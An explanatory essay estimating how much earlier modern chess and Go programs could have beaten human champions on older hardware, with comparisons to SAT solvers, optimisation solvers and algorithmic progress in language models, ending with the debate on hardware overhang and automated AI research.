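The 1998 PC could have run the 15-block network without search in about 71 seconds a move. In a game with 125 moves per side, it would use about two and a half hours, which is slow but possible in serious play. It would play at about 4 dan if the phone app's developer is right. The first programs to hold even low dan ranks on KGS appeared in 2009.

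The 40-block network would take more than five and a half minutes a move on the same PC, or nearly 12 hours per player for a game. It would play like a weak professional, but not within any normal time limit.

The 6-block network is the only one fast enough for the 1998 PC to do some search in 30 seconds, but its strength with four playouts is much less certain. In the phone-app thread, the network ran on a phone for ten seconds a move and won one of two games against a 5-dan setting of the program Crazy Stone. The thread doesn't give the number of playouts, but if the phone did only 100 a move, the 1998 PC would need nearly 12 minutes to do the same search.

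The 2006 PC would come much closer to modern play. It could run the 40-block network with about nine playouts in 30 seconds, for a rating slightly above 3,060, well within the professional range. The 128 playouts estimated to be superhuman would take it about seven and a half minutes a move. The graphics card would need 50 seconds, or a little over three minutes if it ran at a quarter of the assumed speed. With a network trained on later computers, hardware about ten years older than AlphaGo might therefore have been enough to beat a champion.

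## How many years earlier could the champions have been beaten?

For chess, the answer depends on whether the modern engine is compared with the first supercomputer or the first PC to surpass the best humans. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* puts Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop PC from 1994, three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. The first PC program rated higher than any human was Rybka 1.2, which reached 2902 on the Swedish list in 2006, so by that comparison the lead is 12 years.

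The three-year gap compares a new program on a cheap computer with an old program on a very expensive one. The 12-year gap compares PCs with PCs, so it better shows how much the software contributed. AI Impacts has used both milestones, dating superhuman chess programs to 1997 on one page and to 2006 on another. It gives the later date because winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6, with three draws, corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points with a margin of error of nearly 200.

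The date also depends on how long Stockfish may think about each move.

| Basis for the date | Thinking time per move | Date | Years before Deep Blue | Years before Rybka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring hardware overhang* | 21 to 50 seconds, in effect | 1994 | 3 | 12 |
| *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* | About 1 second, in effect | 1997 | 0 | 9 |
| The 2021 ladder at tournament pace | 3 minutes | 1989 | 8 | 17 |

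The 1989 date is for a 33 MHz 386 and leaves little margin for error, because Stockfish 8 would probably rate between 2,800 and 3,000 on that machine and Kasparov peaked at about 2,850. On a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, it would rate about 200 points higher, or 150 to 350 above Kasparov's peak.

### From compute savings to years

A compute saving of *S* converts to years by

years = *T* × log₂ *S*

where *T* is the time in which computers double in speed. Moore's law is often quoted with a doubling time of 18 months. At that rate, the 50-fold saving in Christiano's comparison with Fritz is worth 8.5 years, and Hippke's factor of 100 to 1,000 is worth 10 to 15.

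| Compute saving | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months | Every 29 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 years | 7.5 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 50 | 5.6 years | 8.5 years | 11 years | 14 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13 years | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 24 years |

No single doubling time fits the whole period. In Hippke's list of Stockfish speeds, PCs doubled in speed about every 27 months from 1989 to 1995, every 11 months from 1995 to 1999, and every 29 months from 1999 to 2021. The first two figures are rough because the speeds listed for the oldest machines could be a few times too high or too low. Still, a 1,000-fold speedup would take far fewer years at the late-1990s rate than at the rate since 1999. If speed doubles every 18 months, Hippke's estimate of slightly more than ten years matches only the lower end of his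 range for the compute saving.

Christiano's 50-fold saving applies at the level of the 1995 champion, so the years are counted back from 1995. With a 27-month doubling time, this gives a date around 1982. That date is unreliable because better software helps less on machines that slow.

Stockfish 3 needs a computer 32 times as fast as Stockfish 13 does to play equally well, so this calculation runs forward to future computers instead of back to older ones. Good processors became eight times faster at running Stockfish between 2013 and 2021, doubling in speed every 32 months. At that rate, Stockfish 3 would need a computer from about 2034 to match Stockfish 13 on a computer from 2021, so eight years of programming improved play as much as about 13 years of faster hardware would.

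### Is an engine's 2,850 the same as Kasparov's?

Games between engines show only how strong the engines are relative to each other. To relate their ratings to human ones, the Swedish testers used 337 tournament games that chess computers had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. The Chessprogramming Wiki records six earlier corrections, from 1985 to 1989, which lowered the list's ratings by about 180 points in total.

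In August 2000 the association lowered every rating by another 100 points. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, traces this cut to about 100 games played from 1997 to 2000 between computers and people whose average rating was below 2400. Thoralf Karlsson, the association's chairman, wrote that there would never be enough games between computers and humans to settle how well the computer and human rating scales agreed.

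This correction affects the PC milestone. ChessBase's *Did Kramnik really play against the world's strongest program?* (2002) gives Deep Fritz 7 a Swedish rating of 2763 in October 2002. ChessBase's *The first chess program to break 2800!* (2003) reports that a program first passed 2800 the following July. Without the 100-point cut, Deep Fritz would have been rated 2863, above Kasparov's 2851, four years before Rybka. Stockfish's lead, counted from 1994, would then be 8 years instead of 12.

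Sonas, a statistician, thought even the corrected list rated the top programs too highly. Leading programs were gaining about 70 points a year on it, 40 from hardware and 30 from software. Against people, their average performance rose from 2444 in 1995–97 to 2647 in 1998–2000, but by only 62 more points in 2001–03. The average gain over the whole period was about 44 points a year.

He suggested two reasons. First, an engine that searches 17 plies has a large advantage over one that searches 15, but the extra depth matters less against a person who doesn't look nearly that far ahead. Second, programmers can prepare openings that exploit holes in older programs, which doesn't help as much against humans. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, had argued that the list exaggerated the differences between programs because they all had much the same strengths, so it rated the best programs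 too high and the weakest too low.

If 44 of every 70 rating points carry over to games against people, and the two scales agree at 2500, an engine needs a rating of about 3,055 to play at Kasparov's 2850. The agreement at 2500 is only an assumption, chosen because most of the human opponents were rated around or below that level. The next table shows how much errors in these assumptions matter, using Hippke's ladder at three minutes a move and the four PCs in his list.

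| If engine ratings are too high by | Ladder rating needed | Nodes per second needed | Oldest PC in the list that is fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,850 | 460 | 386, 33 MHz (1989) |
| 100 | 2,950 | 680 | 386, 33 MHz (1989) |
| 200 | 3,050 | 1,900 | Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) |
| 300 | 3,150 | 4,300 | Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) |
| 400 | 3,250 | 15,500 | Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) |

The first column can include errors in the ladder itself, which seems to overrate Stockfish 8 somewhat. Even if all the errors total 300 points, a PC from 1995 is fast enough.

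Matches against the strongest players also suggest that the Swedish scale was about right near the top. Regan lists three between PC programs and top players in 2002 and 2003. Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, Deep Junior drew 3–3 with Kasparov, and Fritz drew 2–2 with Kasparov. The leading programs had Swedish ratings of roughly 2,760 to 2,800, and both players were rated slightly above 2,800. Eighteen games leave a margin of error of over 100 points, and the match computers may have been faster than the Swedish testers' machines. But if the scale had been 300 points too high, the humans should have won clearly. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, which agrees with Rybka's date.

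Results against weaker players can also make an engine look worse than it is. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003) found that the strongest programs scored less than expected when they were rated more than 100 points above their opponents, and more than expected against players rated above 2600. Shredder, for example, scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina, although the players in one were rated 120 points higher on average. Its performance rating was 2740 in that tournament and 2620 in the other. A rating based on games against ordinary masters may therefore understate how well an engine would do against Kasparov.

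Zhukov's simulation of a 386 also lets us compare Stockfish with the programs on the Swedish rating list, because Stockfish played Fruit 2.1, which was only slightly older than the version the Swedish testers rated at 2830. Stockfish's win supports the estimate that 2020 software could have beaten the chess champion around 1989, and Stockfish 8 perhaps a few years later.

### Games against people on slower computers

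PC programs beat Kasparov in 1994, but only in fast games. In May, Fritz 3 entered a blitz tournament in Munich with 17 grandmasters, whose average rating was 2625. Fritz 3 tied with Kasparov, who then won a play-off. Later that year, Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in London.

These results don't show that a PC could have won a match at tournament pace. Hsu notes that a computer first beat a grandmaster at blitz in 1977 but took another 11 years to beat one in a regulation game. He also notes that Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4.5–1.5 to a PC program in fast games but beat it 1.5–0.5 at a slower pace. Taken literally, those scores put the program 191 Elo points ahead of Anand in the fast games and 191 behind him in the slower ones. Both samples are tiny, but they suggest how much a fast time limit can help a computer.

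In 2008 the grandmaster Eugene Perelshteyn, rated 2555, played two games against a modified Rybka 3. He had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and Rybka had a tenth of each. He played White in both games, and Rybka couldn't think during his turns. Banks reported in *Rybka v GM Perelshteyn 1.5-0.5* that Rybka won one game and drew the other.

The handicap was smaller than it looks, because Rybka ran on eight cores at about 3 GHz. The announcement compared this setup to a match at equal time with Rybka on a single 32-bit processor at about 2.4 GHz. A forum member called Marc MP calculated that his 3.2 GHz Pentium was roughly 15 times slower than the match computer, so on that Pentium Rybka would have needed more time than Perelshteyn to search as much as it did in the match. The match therefore provides little evidence about computers of the 1990s.

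Marc MP was also surprised that a program rated 3200 had drawn with a player rated 2555. By the Elo formula, a program with that rating lead would draw at least one of two games about 9% of the time, so the draw is weak evidence that engine ratings overstate the gap to human players. Perelshteyn also had the advantage of playing White in both games.

Pocket Fritz 4 had much weaker hardware. It ran on an HTC Touch HD, according to HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*. That phone had a 528 MHz processor, close to the clock speed of a good PC in 1999, although chips differ in how much work they do per cycle. The program won nine games and drew one, for a performance rating of 2938, according to ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009). It beat a grandmaster rated 2522 in one of those games.

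At such a high score, a single result changes the performance rating a lot. If Pocket Fritz had drawn one of the games it won, it would have scored 9 out of 10, and its performance rating would have been about 130 points lower by the Elo formula. A year earlier, the same line of programs had scored 8 out of 10, for a performance rating of 2691, according to Williamson's *Pocket Fritz 4*.

Regan rated the games differently, by comparing each player's moves with Rybka 3's choices. He put Pocket Fritz at 2905, with a margin of 165, and Deep Blue in its 1997 match at 2850, with a margin of 190. The method measures resemblance to Rybka, which probably favours engines over people, and it rated Kasparov's moves in 1997 at only 2585. But comparing two engines is fairer, and the similar ratings suggest that 2009 software on a phone played about as well as Deep Blue.

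### The fastest machines of each period

A PC wasn't the fastest computer available in any of these years, so a rich enough team could have beaten the champions earlier. But counting nodes alone gives dates that are far too early. Belle, which Ken Thompson built from chips worth about $20,000, became the first machine of national master strength in the early 1980s. It searched about 180,000 positions per second, according to *a short history of computer chess*. That is nearly 400 times the 460 nodes per second that Stockfish 8 needs for 2,850 on the ladder. Deep Thought reached 700,000 positions per second in 1988.

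But Belle couldn't have run Stockfish, because its circuits could only generate and search chess moves the way Thompson had built them to. Deep Blue had the same limitation. Its chips took about ten clock cycles per position, while a Pentium needs about 12,000 for each Stockfish node. They achieved this with a fixed search and a fixed list of positional features. The team could adjust the features' weights but couldn't add features or change the search.

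Deep Blue's chips also searched without a hash table. Campbell and colleagues explain that the chips could connect to an external circuit that would have provided one and supported null-move pruning, but the team ran out of time to use it. According to ChessBase's *thirty years happy birthday fritz 2*, Fritz's programmer, Frans Morsch, credited null-move pruning with making Fritz ten times faster. Deep Blue might therefore have become much stronger without more chess chips.

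General-purpose supercomputers are a better comparison, because they could have run any program that fitted into memory. Cray Blitz, a leading chess program of the 1980s, was ordinary software running on a Cray. In Belle's time, chess programs on supercomputers searched about 5,000 positions per second. At that speed, Stockfish 8 would have searched 900,000 positions in three minutes, enough for a rating of about 3,175 on the ladder. Stockfish may do far more work per position than those programs did, but even at a tenth of that speed it would have reached about 2,850. A supercomputer of the early 1980s might therefore have been fast enough for Stockfish to beat the world champion, about 15 years before Deep Blue did. Nobody has run Stockfish on such a machine, so this date is much less certain than the PC dates.

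Deep Blue's host computer is a safer example. Nearly all of its 30 processors ran at 120 MHz, and each had 1 GB of memory, as much as Hippke gave Stockfish. If one of these processors had run Stockfish 8 only as fast as a 75 MHz Pentium, it would have searched 1.1 million nodes in three minutes, enough for a rating of 3,000 to 3,200.

Using all 30 processors would have helped further, though it is hard to say by how much. Hyatt's formula for parallel search predicts that they would run about 21 times as fast as one, which would take Stockfish past the top of the ladder. Posting as bob in *Deep Blue vs Rybka*, Hyatt said that the formula had held on machines with up to 64 processors sharing one memory. A member called Milos objected that Hyatt had measured how quickly Crafty reached a given depth in test positions, not how much stronger it played. Deep Blue's processors also communicated over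 a network, which makes sharing results harder. Even so, IBM could probably have beaten Kasparov without any of Deep Blue's 480 chess chips if it had had Stockfish 8.

In 1999, Hsu wrote that a redesigned chip searching about 30 million positions per second might make it possible to beat the world champion with a desktop PC or even a laptop. Better programs later did this without special chips.

### What about Go?

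The calculations for KataGo suggest that a fully trained network running on 2006 hardware might have beaten a champion, ten years before AlphaGo did. A PC from about 1998 would have been too slow for normal time limits.

Memory doesn't rule out the older machine. A commenter under *Measuring hardware overhang* pointed out that a program can load these networks one layer at a time, so the whole network never has to fit in memory. KataGo's 40-block network is 189 MB. Reading that much from a disk at 10 MB a second would add about 19 seconds to an evaluation that already takes more than five minutes.

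The same commenter thought that an old computer could probably even train such networks, slowly. In 2019 the Go engine KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after training equivalent to about a year and a half on one graphics processor. If graphics processors doubled in speed every 18 to 24 months, those of 2006 were about 90 to 400 times slower. The same training would then have taken between 140 and 600 years on one card, or a year on 140 to 600 cards.

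A large company could have bought several hundred cards in 2006, but it would have needed to know in advance that the project would work. It would also have needed a training method that David Wu worked out more than a decade later, partly by running experiments on much faster hardware. The ten-year figure for Go therefore applies to playing with a finished network, and is almost no guide to when someone could have made one.

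### Were ideas or computers missing?

One interpretation of these dates is that programmers lacked ideas rather than computing power. By the mid-1990s, ordinary PCs were fast enough to run a champion-level chess program. IBM's own machine also had enough general-purpose processors to do so, but IBM put its effort into special chips. In Go, even Pachi's cluster was powerful enough to run KataGo's 40-block network without search. Wu's savings in training also suggest that early networks needed so much computing power to train partly because better methods had not yet been found.

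The other reading is that the ideas became usable only when computers were fast enough to test them. The early doubts about late move reductions, and the Deep Blue team's doubts about null-move pruning, are consistent with this. In Go, a researcher in 2006 could have trained only a small network for a short time, and a disappointing result would have looked like evidence against the whole approach. AlphaGo's developers started with records of human games, and learning from these takes far less computing than self-play, so an encouraging result might have come somewhat earlier than the amount of computing used to train KataGo suggests.

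In chess, Fruit helps separate the two explanations because it came before mass testing. It was nearly at Kasparov's level on the Swedish testers' Athlon, a processor that went on sale in 2000. Better ideas could therefore have brought a PC program to champion strength about six years before Rybka, without millions of test games. But Fruit would have been much weaker on a Pentium. Reaching Kasparov's level on the PCs of 1989 to 1995 would have required something closer to Stockfish 8, with its years of automated testing.

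Go has no equivalent of Fruit. The best Go programs before neural networks played only at the level of good amateurs, even on large clusters. New ideas were clearly necessary, but the ones that succeeded used an enormous amount of computing to train a network. The second reading therefore seems closer to the truth for Go.

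## Do similar tests outside games give the same answer?

The closest parallel to the chess experiments comes from SAT (satisfiability) solvers. These programs take a logical formula built from true-or-false variables and look for values that make the whole formula true, or prove that no such values exist. Engineers use them to check chip designs and software.

### Old and new SAT solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared new SAT solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. They ran three solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and three solvers from 2003 on a 2.6 GHz Intel Xeon from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. They used a real Pentium III, so they didn't have to estimate its speed. They also ran every solver on the other machine, so the results cover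 all four combinations of old and new solvers and computers.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 machine | Problems solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| siege_v3 (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved an average of 92 problems, and the old solvers on the new machine averaged 91. The best solver on each team solved 105. Counting every problem that at least one member solved, the team of old solvers solved 134 and the team of new solvers solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had done at least as much for SAT solving as faster hardware.

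As in chess, the split between software and hardware depends on which change is counted first. The average solver went from solving 41 problems to solving 186. Software accounts for 35% of that gain if the solver changes first and 66% if the computer does. The figures differ this much because the faster computer let the new solvers solve 94 more problems, but the old ones only 49 more.

The choice of old solvers matters even more. In the first version of the race, Fichte and colleagues used Grasp, from 1996, and zChaff, from 2001, alongside siege_v3. These old solvers solved an average of 80 problems, while the new ones averaged 94. The researchers later dropped Grasp because of a bug in how it read its input, and zChaff because it gave nine wrong answers. The final race therefore compares 20 years of hardware with only 13 to 16 years of software.

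The missing years matter because the dominant method changed around 2000. Older solvers try out values and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. The solvers that took over also identify which choices caused the contradiction and record the cause as a new rule, so they don't repeat the same mistake elsewhere in the search. Of two solvers without this method, Satz, from 1998, solved 7 problems on the old machine and 9 on the new one, and SATO, from 2000, solved 17 and 19. If these two had been the old team, the new solvers would have won easily.

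The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written both a plain backtracking solver, which uses the older method, and one that learns from contradictions. He wrote them in a uniform style, which makes differences in method easier to see. The backtracking solver solved six problems on both the old machine and the one 20 years newer. The learning solver solved 30 on the old machine and 98 on the newer one.

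New software can also do badly on an old machine. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, a competition for solvers, but on the Pentium III it solved 11 fewer problems than MiniSat, a solver from 2008. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware with large caches. They chose not to invite developers to optimise their solvers for the old machine, because they thought this would be unfair to the old solvers. Christiano, by contrast, wanted a modern chess engine that suits slow computers. The SAT comparison may therefore understate what modern ideas could have done in 1999.

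### Solvers for planning problems

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of better software and faster computers for programs that find the best plan within a set of limits. In linear programming, all the limits are linear equations or inequalities. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must also be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder.

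Koch and colleagues measured the hardware gain by running old code on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern Intel i7, which was about 20 times as fast. They measured the software gain by running solvers from 2000–2003 and 2017–2020 on the i7 and comparing the fastest from each period on each problem. The newer software was about 9 times as fast on linear programming problems and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. Software therefore accounts for 42% of the doublings in speed for linear programming and 57% for mixed-integer programming.

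The factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations could solve within a day. Of the 240 mixed-integer problems in the main set, 149 could be solved in that time only by the new solvers, which typically needed less than two minutes. Like Rebel's thousand losses to Stockfish, the old solvers' failures set only a lower limit on the difference. Koch and colleagues show that including unsolved problems in an average can be badly misleading, because the result depends on the time limit. If an unsolved problem counts as taking exactly the time allowed, the speed-up is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. They therefore report the unsolved problems separately.

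Faster hardware would have helped the old solvers with few of those problems. Letting them run for 24 hours instead of 2, which is twelve times as much computing, solved only 14 more problems. According to Koch and colleagues, unsolvable problems almost always become solvable through better algorithms. Once a problem is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware.

Better software also seems to help most on the hardest problems. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of two versions of the solver CPLEX, from 1997 and 2002. The newer version was 12 times as fast on average, but 528 times as fast on problems that had taken the older one more than 27 hours. Part of that difference arises because those problems were chosen for being slow on the old version, which left the most room for improvement.

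Hardware and software used to reinforce each other more than they do now. New methods are mostly designed to shrink the search, while new processors add cores, which help most when there is a large search to divide among them. In 2020 no leading solver used graphics processors. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that graphics processors are now increasingly effective for linear programs, so hardware's contribution may grow again.

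### Do better training methods help small models?

In machine learning, the comparable question is how much computing a better method saves in training a model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that language models needed about 22,000 times less computing in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the sources of that saving by training small models with and without particular improvements.

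Their baseline was the LSTM, a type of network common in language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, as null-move pruning and late move reductions do in Crafty. Including estimates from other studies for changes they didn't test brought the total to about 76.

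The saving grew with the amount of computing. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 2023 training budgets and arrived at a 3,360-fold total saving. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from two changes that save more in larger training runs: the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

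This result extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with more computing. Researchers have put far less work into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so the experiments may understate how well LSTMs can perform. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in training data.

Their main finding still resembles the chess results. If an old engine's work grows by a factor *b*₁ with each ply and a new engine's by *b*₂, the new one reaches the depth that the old one reaches with *N* nodes while searching fewer nodes by a factor of

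saving = *N*^(1 − ln *b*₂ / ln *b*₁)

With growth factors of 6 and 4, the saving is about 8 at 10,000 nodes and 65 at 100 million. Training follows a similar formula. If a model's avoidable error falls as computing to the power −*α*, and *α* is larger for the new method than for the old, then

saving = constant × (computing)^(1 − *α*₁ / *α*₂)

where *α*₁ belongs to the old method and *α*₂ to the new one. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth of the saving over LSTMs at about 63% a year, while training budgets grew 4.1-fold a year. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore raises the saving by a factor of about 2.2.

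At small computing budgets, both formulas give modest savings. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 20, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of hardware progress. Similarly, Stockfish's lead over the programs of the day shrinks as the hardware gets older, toward the era of the 386.

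The match is not exact, because a ply of heavily pruned search adds less playing strength than a ply of full search. The compute saving in chess also grows partly because each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points than the one before.

The choice of baseline matters in machine learning too. In one example, a sequence of modern models grows in size and computing but uses the same method throughout. The sequence shows rapid algorithmic progress when measured against LSTMs, but only a constant twofold advantage, with no further progress, when measured against a standard Transformer.

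### What if AI does the research?

The dependence on scale matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly find better algorithms. A common model multiplies the quality of the algorithms, *A*, by the computing used for training, *T*:

capability = *A* × *T*

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the finding of Gundlach and colleagues to argue that this model is wrong. As an extreme alternative, it proposes

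capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *T* is 100 and automated research raises *A* from 50 to 200. Capability quadruples in the common model but only doubles in the alternative, from 5,000 to 10,000. In the alternative, further improvements in *A* add nothing without more computing power.

The paper also offers another possible explanation for the finding, which is that researchers may have produced methods that suit large amounts of computing because they expected to have more of it each year. If so, researchers whose computing stopped growing might find different methods that work well at a fixed scale. Chess and SAT give this explanation some support. Stockfish's developers test at speeds far above those of a 386, and MapleSat19 did unusually badly on the Pentium III. But nobody has put comparable effort into software for slow machines, so the potential gain is unknown.

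*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) studies whether developers with small budgets can catch up with the leaders. It accepts that much algorithmic progress depends on scale but concludes that this wouldn't change its results.

### How chess entered the debate about AI

Hippke estimated the hardware overhang in chess at a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. If AI in general had an overhang that large, a new program could do on existing computers what people had expected to require machines hundreds of times as fast. Chess shows only that such a gap is possible, because the size of the gap depends on the period and the level of play.

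Christiano drew a more cautious conclusion in December 2021, in an online discussion of an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay criticised forecasts that estimate when advanced AI will arrive by comparing computers with biology. Christiano was interested in takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He applied his 50-fold saving to an imaginary chess project that travelled back to 1995 with 20 years of software progress. The advantage would be large, but a rich enough competitor could overcome it. He noted that the ratio would be much more extreme in a comparison with Deep Blue.

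The 50-fold figure understates what such a project could have done, because it assumes that the project only wanted to match its competitors. On an equal computer, Stockfish 8 would have been perhaps 750 Elo points stronger than Fritz. By Laskos's rule for Houdini, an engine that searches a million nodes per move would have to search about 9,000 times as many to gain 750 points. The rule is unreliable for so large a gain, but competitors would clearly have needed far more than 50 times the computing power to catch up.

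Others in the discussion drew different lessons:

- **Shares change over time.** The participant who suggested that strength grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of computing concluded that hardware matters most at first and software later, so a share measured in one period doesn't apply to another. The participant also expected other problems to behave differently.
- **Cheap computing may buy little.** Another participant pointed out that a fixed chess program turns exponentially growing computing into much slower growth in strength. If acting in the real world is similar, the rapid fall in the price of computing doesn't show that hardware is the main cause of progress.
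- **New programs may need new machines.** Someone argued that new algorithms work badly on old hardware, which would suggest that much software work consists of adapting to bigger computers. Another participant objected that modern Stockfish beats historical engines with equal resources until the machines are too old to have enough memory. The evidence from slowed-down engines favours the objection, although Stockfish's advantage does shrink.

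### Was chess a biased choice?

A reader commenting on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argued that the way people came to study chess makes it a poor guide to AI, since a problem has a long, steady record of progress only if nobody solved it quickly. The reader said chess had progressed through many small, specialised tricks, whereas elsewhere a single paper can reduce the computing needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

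Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases in problems that people already cared about. He agreed that researchers chose board games early because there was an obvious way to begin, but he thought the main advantage of chess was its consistent measure of performance. He added that machine learning is also a slow accumulation of little tricks. He was willing to pay for similar studies of other problems, such as factoring numbers.

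The later evidence supports the reader on one point, that a single change can outweigh many small ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain in language models, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. SAT solving had a similar jump around 2000, and the result of the race between software and hardware depends heavily on whether the old solvers date from before or after it. But neither jump approaches 20 orders of magnitude on the measurements available, and the solvers for planning problems improved through many smaller steps. Chess is therefore a reasonable example of steady progress, but it can't reliably show how often jumps occur in other fields.

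Recent research on AI progress seems to make little use of the tests on old chess hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* does cite studies of SAT solvers, mathematical programming and game playing as evidence that algorithms have mattered about as much as hardware across computer science. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses measurements by Gundlach and colleagues to study the effects of automated AI research. Those measurements are more relevant to that question because they cover the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the chess tests mostly cover the computing power needed to run a finished program.
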